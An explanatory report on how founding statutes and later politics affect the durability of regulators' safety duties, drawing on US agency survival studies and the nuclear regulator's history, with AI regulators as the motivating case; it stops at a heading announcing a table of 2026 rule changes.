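# How the founding laws of AI regulators are designed, and whether their safety duties last

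## What a founding law fixes and how it can be undone

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments have founded a number of AI bodies since 2023, and the politicians behind them may soon leave office. Whether a regulator's safety duties last may depend on how it was founded, or more on later elections, budgets and appointments. Political scientists have argued over versions of this question since the 1980s, mostly about American agencies.

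In this report, the founding text is the statute, executive order, decision or announcement that creates a body and sets out its work. The body's mandate is the set of purposes, duties and powers in that text. A safety duty is a legal requirement to prevent or reduce harm, and it may fall on the regulator (to inspect plants, say) or on the firms it oversees (to test a product before sale). The enacting coalition is the legislators, officials and interest groups whose agreement produced the text. Survival covers both a duty's wording and its practice, which have to be checked separately because a duty can stay in the law long after anyone has stopped carrying it out.

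### Kinds of founding text

An announcement is the weakest way to found a regulator. A minister or department head declares that a body exists, and a successor can rename or close it with another announcement. An executive order, a US president's written instruction to the executive branch, has more authority inside government, but a later president can revoke it by signing a new one. Howell and Lewis (2002) found that when presidents cannot persuade Congress to build an agency they want, they often create one themselves. However, an executive order cannot appropriate money, and it cannot place new duties on private firms unless an existing law gives the president that power.

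Most US agencies rest on statute, as Gersen notes in *Designing Agencies* (2011). Passing or repealing a federal statute requires the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so statutes are hard to pass and hard to remove. Moe explains in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that an agency can therefore outlast the coalition that created it. Creating an agency may take a strong coalition, but a weaker or different one, or a few allies who hold a veto at the time, can block a bill to abolish it.

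This protection depends on the constitutional system. In a parliamentary system, one party or coalition usually controls both the government and the legislature, so a new majority can repeal what the old one passed. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) reviews work by Moe and Michael Caldwell, who concluded that writing protections into law is therefore a poor way to make policy last in such systems. In the European Union, by contrast, the Commission must propose any change to a regulation, and both the Parliament and the member states' Council must accept it.

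A constitution ranks above all of these. Amending the American one takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Some constitutions provide for central banks or electoral commissions, but they rarely provide for safety regulators. The detailed rules that an agency writes under its statute rank lowest. They contain much of what firms have to do, and the agency can rewrite them itself if it follows the required procedure.

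### Procedures that favour the groups present at the start

The best-known theory of why founders choose one design over another comes from two papers of 1987 and 1989. The second, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, compares the enacting coalition to an employer who cannot watch an employee all day. Holding hearings and investigating an agency takes legislators time. They can save most of that time by relying on the people a law is supposed to help, who will complain loudly if the agency strays (the paper calls this a "fire alarm"). But a complaint helps only if the legislators can then correct the problem, and the paper mainly argues that very often they can't.

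Suppose the House of Representatives wants a strict rule, the president wants a loose one, and the Senate prefers something in between. They settle near the middle, but the agency then writes a loose rule. The House would pass a bill restoring the bargain, but the president would veto it because he now has the policy he wanted from the start. More generally, each of the three has a preferred policy, and the three points form a triangle. Wherever the agency moves within the triangle, at least one of the three prefers the result to the original deal and blocks any bill to restore it. If the agency moves outside the triangle, all three will agree to act, but they will be bargaining from a new starting position and will probably reach a different deal. The model leaves out veto overrides and covers only a single round of bargaining. McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings could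 produce more complicated patterns.

The paper's example is the US Clean Air Act. After Congress amended it in 1970, courts held that the law required the government to prevent "significant deterioration" of air quality, a reading that the coalition of 1970 had arguably not foreseen. According to the paper, Congress and the president could not restore the earlier policy because some of them preferred the new one. But Congress could guard against further surprises, and in 1977 it required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep a fuller written record and give clearer reasons for its rules. As a single example chosen to illustrate the model, the Act shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does.

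If repair is unreliable, founders have to act in advance. Where they know exactly what they want, they can write it into the law. Where the right policy depends on knowledge that keeps changing, they can still choose the procedures, which determine whose information counts. The burden of proof is the clearest case. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. For chemicals, when the paper appeared, the regulator had to show that a substance was dangerous before it could keep it off the market. Putting the burden on the regulator helps chemical companies even if nobody there wants to help them. Procedures also slow an agency down. In formal rulemaking under American law, the agency has to announce its plan, invite comment, hold a hearing with cross-examination and publish a record that supports its decision. These steps give every affected group time to contact its representative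 in Congress.

McCubbins and colleagues expect three things of an agency designed this way. Its political environment will resemble the one in which the law was passed, and each group that took part in the debate will keep some access to the agency. Its procedures will "stack the deck" for the groups the coalition favoured. And it will run on autopilot, changing as those groups' wishes change, without a new law. The 1987 paper states explicitly that such an agency continues to reflect its founders' politics long after the coalition has dispersed.

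On this theory, a policy lasts as long as the groups behind it keep using their advantages. If a group dwindles away, politicians will not much mind when the policy drifts. This is a problem for safety duties, because the people a future accident might injure are not an organised group in the way that manufacturers are. The paper suggests a partial remedy. An agency will depend far less on what well-organised interests choose to tell it if it has money for its own research, funds to help poorly organised interests take part, and a lenient standard of review in court.

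Not all tests have supported the theory. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the agency that ran Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, handled public comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The theory predicted that the agency would respond most to the doctors whom the reform was intended to benefit, but it responded more to those who expected their fees to fall. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means, as the study acknowledges, but it did not do so through the comment procedure.

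### Founders who fear losing power, and opponents who bargain

McCubbins and colleagues worried mostly about an agency that disobeys a coalition still in office. Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, asked what happens after that coalition loses power. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, he wrote that today's winners can design an agency as they like, but a winning group "does not own what it creates", and its opponents may later take control of it with every legal right to wreck it.

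Moe's 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, according to Wikisum's notes, lists how anxious founders try to protect an agency from political interference. They write detailed legislation with rigid constraints. They staff the agency with professionals, who tend to resist such interference, and keep political appointees few. They also oppose formal provisions for political oversight, look for a safe home for the agency within government, and send disputes to the courts. Such features are called insulation, which includes fixed terms of office, an independent source of funding, and removal protection, meaning that the head or members can be dismissed only for stated causes.

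Founders who bind later politicians also bind themselves, and Moe argues that they end up choosing structures they would never choose on technical grounds. Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe a similar trade-off for regulators that are independent of ministers. They say independence makes policy more durable, deepens expertise and gives industry a steadier environment, but weakens public accountability and risks capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

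The founders of an agency seldom get everything they want, because they usually need some of their opponents' votes. Opponents who cannot stop an agency bargain to make it less effective. They ask for procedures that let them delay and appeal, for "objective" assessments of the consequences of each decision, and for appointment rules that let politicians influence the agency later. The president then adds his own layer of control. Moe studied the American regulators of consumer products, workplace safety and the environment. He found that labour unions had written awkward devices into the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's statute to force the agency to act, and that business had obtained a fragmented structure in return. He concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". A safety duty that looks weak after twenty years may therefore have been written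 that way as a compromise.

Murray Horn treated durability as a problem of making believable promises. In Moe's summary, legislators offer interest groups laws in return for campaign contributions and other support. But legislators cannot bind the next legislature, and the groups will give less now for a benefit they doubt will last. So legislators create an agency that must pursue the agreed aims and that later politicians will find hard to redirect. In Horn's account, this insulation makes the promise believable, and the enacting coalition might not form without it.

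Moe thinks these accounts of bargaining leave out the losers, who never agreed to the deal and cannot walk away from it as they could from a bad contract. This matters for durability because the people who lost at the founding are the most likely to reopen the law when they win power.

### Two kinds of drift

In the literature, bureaucratic drift is the risk that a regulator's staff depart from what its founders wanted, and coalition drift is the risk that later politicians use the regulator for aims its founders opposed.

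In 1989 Horn and Kenneth Shepsle proposed that founders who reduce the risk of an agency's staff straying from the law's aims tend to increase the risk of later politicians undermining those aims, and vice versa. The usual way to control staff is to let politicians appoint and dismiss the agency's head, cut its budget, demand reports and overrule its decisions. Later governments inherit these powers and can use them against the law's aims. Removing the powers guards against hostile governments, but it leaves the staff answerable to fewer people.

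The trade-off is not absolute, because detailed procedures, precise statutory wording and deadlines bind both staff and successors. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) starts from a Congress and president of the same party, who have less reason to fear that the agency will stray and so might give it broad discretion. But one party's control of both always ends, and the discretion then passes to somebody else. A statutory deadline can push the agency to finish its rules while the people who passed the law are still in office.

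But the effects of a rigidly worded law can change as the world changes, even though its text stays the same. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* calls this "drift", another sense of the word, and proposes delegating decisions to an agency with some autonomy. AI statutes are exposed to this kind of drift because several define a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) by the computing power it uses or the revenue it earns. A threshold that covers a handful of companies one year may cover many more, or the wrong ones, a few years later.

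### A worked example

Suppose a coalition founding a safety regulator is choosing between two designs. Under the flexible design, ministers can direct the regulator and replace its head at will. The insulated design has fixed terms, protection from removal and separate funding. The table shows the value of each design to the founders, using invented numbers.

| Design | While the founders govern | While their rivals govern |
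|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 10 | 2 |
| Insulated | 7 | 6 |

If the founders' chance of losing power is *p*, the flexible design is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* on average, or 10 − 8*p*, and the insulated design is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 7 − *p*. The founders therefore prefer the insulated design when *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. At a 20% chance of losing power, the flexible design is worth 8.4 and the insulated one 6.8. At 60%, they are worth 5.2 and 6.4.

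The rivals' chance of being out of power is 1 − *p*. If they face the same payoffs for a regulator of their own, then when the founders are 80% sure of staying in office, the founders leave their regulator flexible and the rivals will insulate theirs if they ever get the chance to legislate. Both sides insulate only when the founders' chance of staying in office is between 43% and 57%. De Figueiredo also found, in a fuller model where the two sides interact repeatedly, that only the group that usually loses will insulate when elections are predictable. The example cannot show his other finding, that uncertain elections make it easier for the two sides to keep a truce in which neither dismantles the other's programmes. The earlier, informal literature had expected the reverse.

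### Routes of later change

A founding text that is hard to repeal may still be easy to get around. Opponents of a duty have at least nine routes.

- Amendment or repeal: the legislature rewrites or deletes the duty, or lets it lapse under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it.
- Postponement: the legislature or regulator moves the starting date, so that the duty stays in the text and binds nobody for the time being.
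- Reorganisation or renaming: the government merges the body, moves it or gives it a new name and new priorities.
- Dismissal and appointment: a new government replaces the people in charge with others who read the mandate differently.
- Funding: US law separates authorization, the permission for a programme to exist and spend, from appropriation, the act that provides the money, so Congress can leave a duty in place and starve it.
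- Added objectives: lawmakers give the body a further aim, such as economic growth, which it must weigh against safety; if the aim is to promote the industry it oversees, the body has a dual mandate.
- Court rulings: judges narrow a power, widen a duty or strike down a protection such as the limits on dismissal.
- Non-enforcement: officials stop inspecting, investigating or imposing penalties, and the text stays as it was.
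- Override by a higher level of government: a federal law displaces state law (preemption), entirely or, under floor preemption, only where the state law is weaker.

The ways to undo a founding law differ in how many people have to agree. Repealing an American statute requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Firing an agency's head may require only the president, and leaving the law unenforced may require only the agency's head. McCubbins and colleagues noted that a president who can fire agency heads and issue executive orders can shift policy without the consent of either chamber, and they expected Congress to care more about structure for that reason. They also describe the appropriations rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids an agency to spend money on a particular case or investigation, as an easy way to hold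 an agency to the original bargain. A rider can just as easily prevent an agency from carrying out a duty it has had for years.

### The case for later politics

All of this theory assumes that an agency's structure lasts. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* points out that if later politicians can easily change the structure, the policies it was supposed to protect are as exposed as any others. Congress abolished two insulated independent commissions, the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Gersen likewise rejects the common belief that agencies last forever. The two commissions are imperfect evidence on safety, since by then they mainly handled economic regulation, but they show that insulation can fail completely.

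A broader version of the objection is that the founding is only the first round. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, describes regulation as a continuing contest for influence among Congress, the president, the courts and the agencies, in which a new programme merely opens new opportunities and risks for each of them. Moe would accept much of that, since he too saw structural choice as a fight that never ends, with opponents always looking for an opening. The dispute is over his claim that the choices made in the first period are normally "far more enduring, and consequential" than later ones.

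In the worked example, the founders get 6 points from an insulated regulator under rival rule only if the insulation holds. If there is an even chance that the rivals strip it away and leave the founders with 2, their average payoff under rival rule falls to 4, and they should insulate the regulator only when their chance of losing power exceeds 60%. If the insulation never holds, they should not insulate it at all.

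Counting which regulators survive won't show whether a founding law's design or later politics matters more to how long a duty lasts. Founders insulate regulators from political control when they expect to lose power, so insulated regulators will tend to face more hostile successors, and a comparison that ignores this understates how useful insulation is. Another bias runs the other way: a purpose with wide public support may get a strong statute and also face few attacks, which makes the statute look more effective than it is. Better evidence would compare regulators of different design under the same hostile government, or duties of different strength within the same law. If design matters, we would expect the better-protected duties to last longer in those comparisons, and opponents to turn to the routes the founders left open. If later politics matters more, we would expect a duty's survival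 to depend on who governs and which groups still defend it, regardless of the founding text.

Studying a single regulator means finding out how long the drafting took, who took part, what the safety duty said, what changes to it were later attempted and by which route, and what remains both in force and in use. Who took part is easy to neglect, but if McCubbins and colleagues are right, a group that was absent when the law was written will have no procedures that favour it afterwards.

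## What studies of many agencies and constitutions show about survival

### How often agencies close

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the belief that agencies last forever by checking how many of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. Only about 15% had. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, objects that this method leaves out every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it favours durable agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of Kaufman's agencies did the core work of the state, which governments seldom drop.

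Lewis instead studied 423 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, which were most of the entries in the government's official manual apart from advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997 the government had closed 250 of them, or 59%. His result differs from Kaufman's partly because they defined an agency's death differently. According to Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Lewis counted an agency as dead if both its name and its functions changed, while Kaufman did so only if the boundary around the group of people had disappeared. Lewis would therefore count an agency as dead if it kept its staff but got a new name and new functions, and Kaufman would not.

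The share of agencies that close also depends on how long researchers track them, so researchers usually use a hazard rate, the chance that an agency operating at the start of a year will close during it. At a constant 2% a year, an agency has about a 60% chance of lasting 25 years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. At 4% a year, those chances fall to about 36% and 13%. A small difference in the annual rate therefore becomes large over the life of a regulator. Kaufman's 15% over fifty years is equivalent to roughly 0.3% a year. Lewis's 250 closures occurred over some 6,400 years of agency life, which is about 4% a year.

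### Which features lower the risk

Lewis then asked whether agencies insulated from the president last longer. He looked at five features. Congress may create an agency by statute, and its leaders may serve fixed terms. Some agencies have party balancing, which limits how many of their leaders may belong to one party. Some are exempt from the normal budget review by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Congress also exempted some agencies from presidential plans to merge or abolish agencies. This exemption mattered mainly before 1984, when presidents could often submit such plans and they took effect unless Congress objected.

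The table converts Lewis's estimates into percentage changes in the yearly risk of closure. The estimates control for the agency's type of work, its size, whether it was meant to be temporary, the politics of its founding, and later events such as wars and changes of party. The last column gives his predictions from a related model for agencies with and without each feature.

| Feature | Change in yearly risk | Chance of lasting fifty years |
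|---|---|---|
| Founded by statute | −46% | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Exempt from presidential reorganisation | −90% | substantially higher |
| Exempt from normal OMB review | −70% | about 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms | −37% | about 35%, against 25% |
| Party balancing | −54% | more than twice as high |

For an agency with a 4% risk of ending each year, being founded by statute would cut that risk to about 2.2% and raise the agency's chance of lasting 25 years from 36% to 58%.

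These estimates are not equally solid. The huge effect of exemption from reorganisation depends on a single closure among the exempt agencies, that of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and Lewis advises care with it. Only 23 agencies had party balancing. The result for fixed terms is the weakest, because it passes only a lenient statistical test and fails even that in two of his alternative versions. Fixed terms may also give less protection from presidents than is commonly thought. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

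He also found that putting a board or commission in charge roughly doubles the risk of closure, other things equal. By his estimates, a commission whose members have fixed terms but no party balancing is about a quarter more likely to be closed than an agency with a single head and neither protection. A commission with both protections is about 40% less likely to be closed than that same agency. Selin (2013) recorded 50 design features of 321 federal agencies in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* and found that the label "independent commission" is a poor guide to which protections a body has. For example, members of the Federal Communications Commission have no removal protection in statute, while members of six bureaus inside ordinary departments do.

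In the same estimates, politics after an agency's founding also affects its survival. An agency's yearly risk of being abolished rises by 65% when the White House passes to a party other than the one that held it at the agency's founding, enough to cancel the benefit of fixed terms and most of the benefit of a statute. The risk is also about 60% higher when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. A change of majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect of its own. Lewis also puts a regulator's chance of lasting fifty years at about 48%, compared with 25% for other agencies.

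Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because Congress mostly doesn't want to abolish them, even though a new majority could repeal the insulation along with everything else. Presidents change abruptly, but the middle of Congress moves slowly, so an agency the president can't easily steer will tend to produce policies that Congress can live with. In support, he notes that fixed terms and party balancing do little to make an agency harder to abolish, yet agencies that have them last longer. This evidence is suggestive, but half of it is the shaky result for fixed terms. Lewis also had no measure of agencies' actual policies and assumed that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress.

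### New Deal agencies and a second test

Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's conclusions more strictly by following 63 federal bodies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Roosevelt and a Congress controlled by his party created all of them during the same economic crisis, so differences in founding politics can explain less of the variation in survival than they can in a sample covering fifty years. By 2007, 16 of the 63 still existed.

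Some design features predicted survival, but their effects changed as agencies aged. Being run by a board or commission raised an agency's risk of closure for the first six or seven years and lowered it afterwards. Being outside any larger department had the same effect, except that the change came after about five and a half years. The results for distance from the president depended on how it was measured. On a five-point scale, greater distance raised the risk for about the first four years and lowered it later, but a simpler measure showed roughly the opposite pattern.

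Bodies founded by statute did not reliably last longer. The 25 created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but once Boin and colleagues allowed for other characteristics, they could not distinguish the gap from chance. Sunset clauses did not reliably shorten a body's life either. Boin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a closing date may protect a new body because opponents see little reason to attack something that is due to expire.

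Democratic presidents working with Democratic Congresses made 83% of the closures of New Deal agencies, even though their party had created the agencies. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, closed none of them.

Only 47 bodies in the study closed, and the fullest model estimates 20 separate effects from them, so it could easily miss a real benefit of moderate size. The lack of a clear statute effect is therefore weak evidence that statutes do nothing. The reversals with age are more interesting, because an average over an agency's whole life would hide them.

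Kuipers and colleagues later studied 142 independent federal agencies (those outside the cabinet departments). They too found that being founded by statute or having a board did not significantly help an agency survive. Unlike the New Deal study, theirs found that agencies with sunset clauses closed sooner, as did those with the smallest budgets. Changes to an agency's stated mission made no significant difference, which counts against the common view that agencies survive by adapting. Once there were more than 64 independent agencies, each additional one was associated with a higher risk of closure for the rest.

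That pressure was strongest for agencies between about three and nine years old, especially once the president who had created them had left office. If the pattern holds more widely, a new regulator is most at risk in the years just after its founders leave. Opponents were not always responsible, though, since 60% of the closures happened under a president of the same party as the founding one.

Every agency in this sample was outside the departments, so these agencies varied less in insulation than those in Lewis's sample, which may explain some of the disagreement. Together, the three studies give reasonable grounds for thinking that design affects how long an agency lasts, but they don't support a fixed ranking of protections.

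### When the agency outlives the duty

All of these figures are about organisations. Lewis notes that when the US government closes an agency, it nearly always hands the functions to another one. For example, it replaced four narcotics agencies with the Drug Enforcement Administration to strengthen their work, but Lewis counts all four as deaths.

The Bureau of Mines shows that an agency can survive for years after its duty moves elsewhere. Boin and colleagues describe how the government founded it in the early twentieth century to make mining safer, then set up another agency in 1973 to regulate and inspect mines. The bureau carried on for more than twenty years. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress refused to fund it, and it closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs. Someone counting agencies would date the change to 1995, but mine inspection had moved to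 the other agency in 1973.

A duty can also change while its agency survives. Selin points out that few agencies still work under the rules they started with. Congress had amended the statute of the Department of Energy, founded in 1977, more than 40 times by 2013. She also describes how agencies keep following provisions that are no longer valid. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress block an agency's decision without passing a new law. Hundreds of such provisions remain in the US Code, and agencies generally treat them as valid to avoid quarrels with congressional committees.

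Political scientists have also studied what happens to statutes after they pass. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan examined when Congress amends major laws and found that both conditions at enactment and later politics matter. Jordan Ragusa examined when Congress repeals them. This work comes closer to showing whether duties survive, but counting amendments without reading them reveals little about safety, because an amendment may weaken a duty, strengthen it or fix a drafting error. Repeals are clearer, but counting them misses duties that Congress has narrowed or stopped funding.

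Whether officials still carry out a duty is harder to measure across many agencies. In *Agency Design and Political Control*, Berry and Gersen used spending as a substitute because they saw no common scale for comparing, say, a clean-air rule with a merger decision. They traced about $25 trillion that federal agencies paid out between 1984 and 2007 and compared what the same congressional district received from the same agency before and after its representative changed. This comparison controls for lasting differences between districts, such as those that lead a housing department to spend more in cities.

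A district received about 5% more from the average agency when its representative belonged to the president's party. This advantage grew by nearly 7 points for each 22-percentage-point increase in the share of an agency's top posts held by political appointees. There was no significant advantage at agencies with the fewest appointees. Agencies with many appointees who had needed Senate approval responded more to the majority party in the House, while agencies with many appointees who had not needed approval responded more to the president's party.

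Insulation seems to reduce presidents' influence, at least when it means putting career staff in senior posts. Berry and Gersen found few reliable effects for other design features. Their data included only four commissions, so they could say little about the design that most interests students of regulation. They also found that agencies founded under divided government were no less responsive than others. Decisions to inspect a plant or fine a company may not follow the same pattern as grants, because companies usually want fewer inspections and fines.

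### Haste, crises and constitutions

There is little evidence on whether hurried drafting makes a safety duty end sooner. Lewis, Boin and Kuipers did not record how long any founding law took to write. Their closest evidence comes from the New Deal agencies, which Boin and colleagues call "hastily conceived" and whose founders had little experience of designing such bodies. Of these agencies, 54% lasted no more than 12 years, compared with 49% of the postwar agencies that Lewis studied. A quarter of the New Deal agencies still existed after seventy years, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

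The comparison is rough. Some New Deal bodies were created to hand out emergency relief and had little to do once the Depression was over, which makes the group look more fragile than it was. We also have no group of slowly drafted agencies from the same years for comparison. Still, if agencies created in haste usually failed to survive, we would expect a much wider gap than five points. An agency's survival doesn't show that its original duties lasted, since an agency can survive a badly written statute by having Congress rewrite it.

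Founding by executive order might be a proxy for speed, because a president can sign an order without waiting for committees and votes. But an order is also easier to undo than a statute, so Lewis's finding that agencies created by executive action die sooner could reflect either how quickly they were created or how easily they can be undone. The two smaller studies did not find a reliable gap in survival.

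Research on laws passed after disasters consists largely of histories of particular laws, which can show how a crisis led to legislation but not whether such laws last less long than others. It is also hard to tell why a duty in such a law erodes, because a disaster shortens the time for drafting, draws in people who would otherwise ignore the subject and temporarily weakens the industry's resistance. The duty may erode because its wording was rushed or because public attention moved on.

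Constitutions offer better evidence on how founders should work. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if a wide range of groups helped make them and if the text was detailed and fairly easy to amend. They argue that groups with a stake in a constitution will defend it, that bargaining over details settles disputes that would otherwise come back, and that amendment lets a country adjust its constitution without replacing it.

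The finding about inclusion fits the argument of McCubbins and colleagues that a regulator keeps serving the groups that were present at its founding. It also suggests that haste might do harm by leaving out groups that are slow to organise. But this is an inference from constitutions to ordinary statutes, and survival means something different for each. A constitution survives amendment because the rest of the document stays in force. If Congress amends a regulator's statute, it may remove the safety duty. Ease of amendment could therefore help the agency last longer but make the duty easier to remove.

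### Founders do not choose designs at random

Every study of design and survival has to deal with selection. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* (Wood and Bohte, 2004) examines the original design of 141 federal agencies that Congress created by statute between 1879 and 1988. Wood and Bohte found that conflict between the president and Congress, conflict among coalitions, electoral turnover and the dominance of one party all affected an agency's structure, procedures and monitoring. They did not try to explain how long agencies last.

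If strong supporters make an agency more likely both to be insulated and to survive, a researcher can overestimate the effect of insulation. Suppose, as an invented example, that insulation has no effect on survival. Half of all agencies have strong supporters and a 2% yearly risk of closure, and the other half have weak supporters and a 4% risk. Strong supporters insulate 80% of their agencies, and weak supporters insulate 20%. After 25 years, about 55% of the insulated agencies would still exist, compared with 41% of the rest. A researcher who had no measure of support would wrongly attribute the 14-point gap to insulation.

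Lewis tried to rule this out by allowing for divided government at the founding, the size of the majority, how long it had held power and how many seats had changed hands at the last election. His conclusions held. He also separated regulators from other agencies, in case the politics of regulation explained both their design and their long lives. But he acknowledges that the ideal measure would be an agency's support among the people it serves, which he did not have. The size of a majority in Congress doesn't show how much its members care about a particular agency or whether they will defend it for decades.

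The New Deal study reduces the problem because all of its agencies had broadly the same founders. Among them, agencies created by statute did not clearly last longer, as we would expect if part of the benefit Lewis found came from the coalitions behind the statutes. But Roosevelt's agencies still had different supporters. The farmers, investors and unemployed workers they served differed greatly in how long they stayed organised, and 47 closures are too few to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of design.

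## Nuclear power and aviation: laws that told one agency to promote and to protect

Congress told both the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Aviation Agency to promote an industry and keep it safe, and later tried to remove the duty to promote. In 1974, it moved the promotion of nuclear power to a different agency. In 1996, it changed the wording of the aviation agency's mandate without splitting the agency.

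### The Atomic Energy Acts

Congress took about seven months to pass the first nuclear law. Senator Brien McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945, and President Truman signed it the following August. Scientists from the wartime bomb project had lobbied hard against an earlier bill that they thought gave the army too much control. No nuclear industry existed yet, so the argument was mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in control.

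The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with a monopoly on material for bombs and reactors. The law's "paramount objective" was defence, followed by public welfare, the standard of living, free competition and world peace. The first major programme it listed was "assisting and fostering private research and development". The commission could set health and safety standards, but protecting the public from radiation was not among the law's stated aims.

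In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to let private companies own reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drafted a new Act, and he signed it at the end of August. Manufacturers and electricity companies now had a stake in the Act's terms. The longest fight was over whether the government should generate nuclear electricity itself, and safety got much less attention.

The 1954 Act contains both duties. Its declaration of policy, which is still in the U.S. Code, sets the aim of making the "maximum contribution to the general welfare" from atomic energy, again subject to defence. The Act also created a programme to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses, as far as defence and public health allowed. The protective duty appears in the findings, which call for regulation "to protect the health and safety of the public". Section 182, on licence applications, gives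 this duty practical force (Congress, 1954). An applicant must give the commission enough information for it to find that a plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define "adequate". For the type of licence that most early power reactors received, it also directed the commission to impose no more regulation than it needed to fulfil its duties.

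The two duties came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The AEC, which badly wanted private companies to build reactors, withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit on the understanding that the applicants would settle the open safety questions before start-up. Congress responded to the secrecy in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a basis in law and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications. Labour unions sued over the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Act allowed this two-step approach. Part of the reactor's fuel melted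 in 1966, though without a serious release of radiation.

By the early 1970s electricity companies were ordering much larger plants, and some engineers at the national laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled the budget for safety research, and its director preferred to spend the money on a new reactor type. The engineers' doubts came out at public hearings in 1972 and 1973 and damaged the commission's reputation. This is good evidence that the dual mandate did harm, because one manager was dividing the same budget between promotion and safety.

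### The split of 1974 and the meaning of "adequate protection"

In June 1973 President Nixon proposed dividing the AEC, and in October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which divided it. The government acted partly out of concern about safety, but after the oil embargo of late 1973 it also wanted a single agency for energy research. That agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over the AEC's promotional work, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety.

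Congress gave the NRC several of the protections that Lewis associated with longer-lived agencies. It created the NRC by statute and gave its five members fixed terms. No more than three members may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The safety duty passed to the NRC with its wording unchanged.

Many of the AEC's staff also moved to the NRC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC, even though the split had removed the formal conflict between promotion and safety five years earlier. The commission said the NRC was preoccupied with licensing and reluctant to apply new standards to plants it had already approved.

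Since then, judges and commissioners have had to work out what "adequate protection" requires. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC must require adequate protection whatever it costs, but may consider cost when it demands more safety than that. Under the commission's own rules, an extra requirement for an existing plant normally has to improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the expense. Which safety measures are weighed against cost therefore depends largely on what the commissioners count as adequate protection.

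The commission has changed what counts as adequate protection without any change in the Act. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and treated this as necessary for adequate protection. In 2019 it turned the order into a permanent rule. The commissioners voted three to two to drop a draft requirement that the emergency equipment withstand the floods and earthquakes in the latest estimates for each site, and left that question to be settled plant by plant.

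### The NRC since 2024

The ADVANCE Act passed the House 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. It required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commission adopted a mission statement about protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This falls well short of restoring the AEC's promotional duty, since Congress did not change the licensing standard. But companies and senators can quote the new language when NRC staff ask for more analysis.

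President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors (Power Magazine, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). The order also pressed the commission to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. It blamed the regulator for the industry's decline, noting that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but only two new ones had entered service since. These figures don't show how much of the decline was the regulator's fault, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1970s and construction costs rose.

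At the signing, the White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. In January 2026 he made Ho Nieh, a former NRC inspector, chairman.

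The table shows the main rule changes of 2026.

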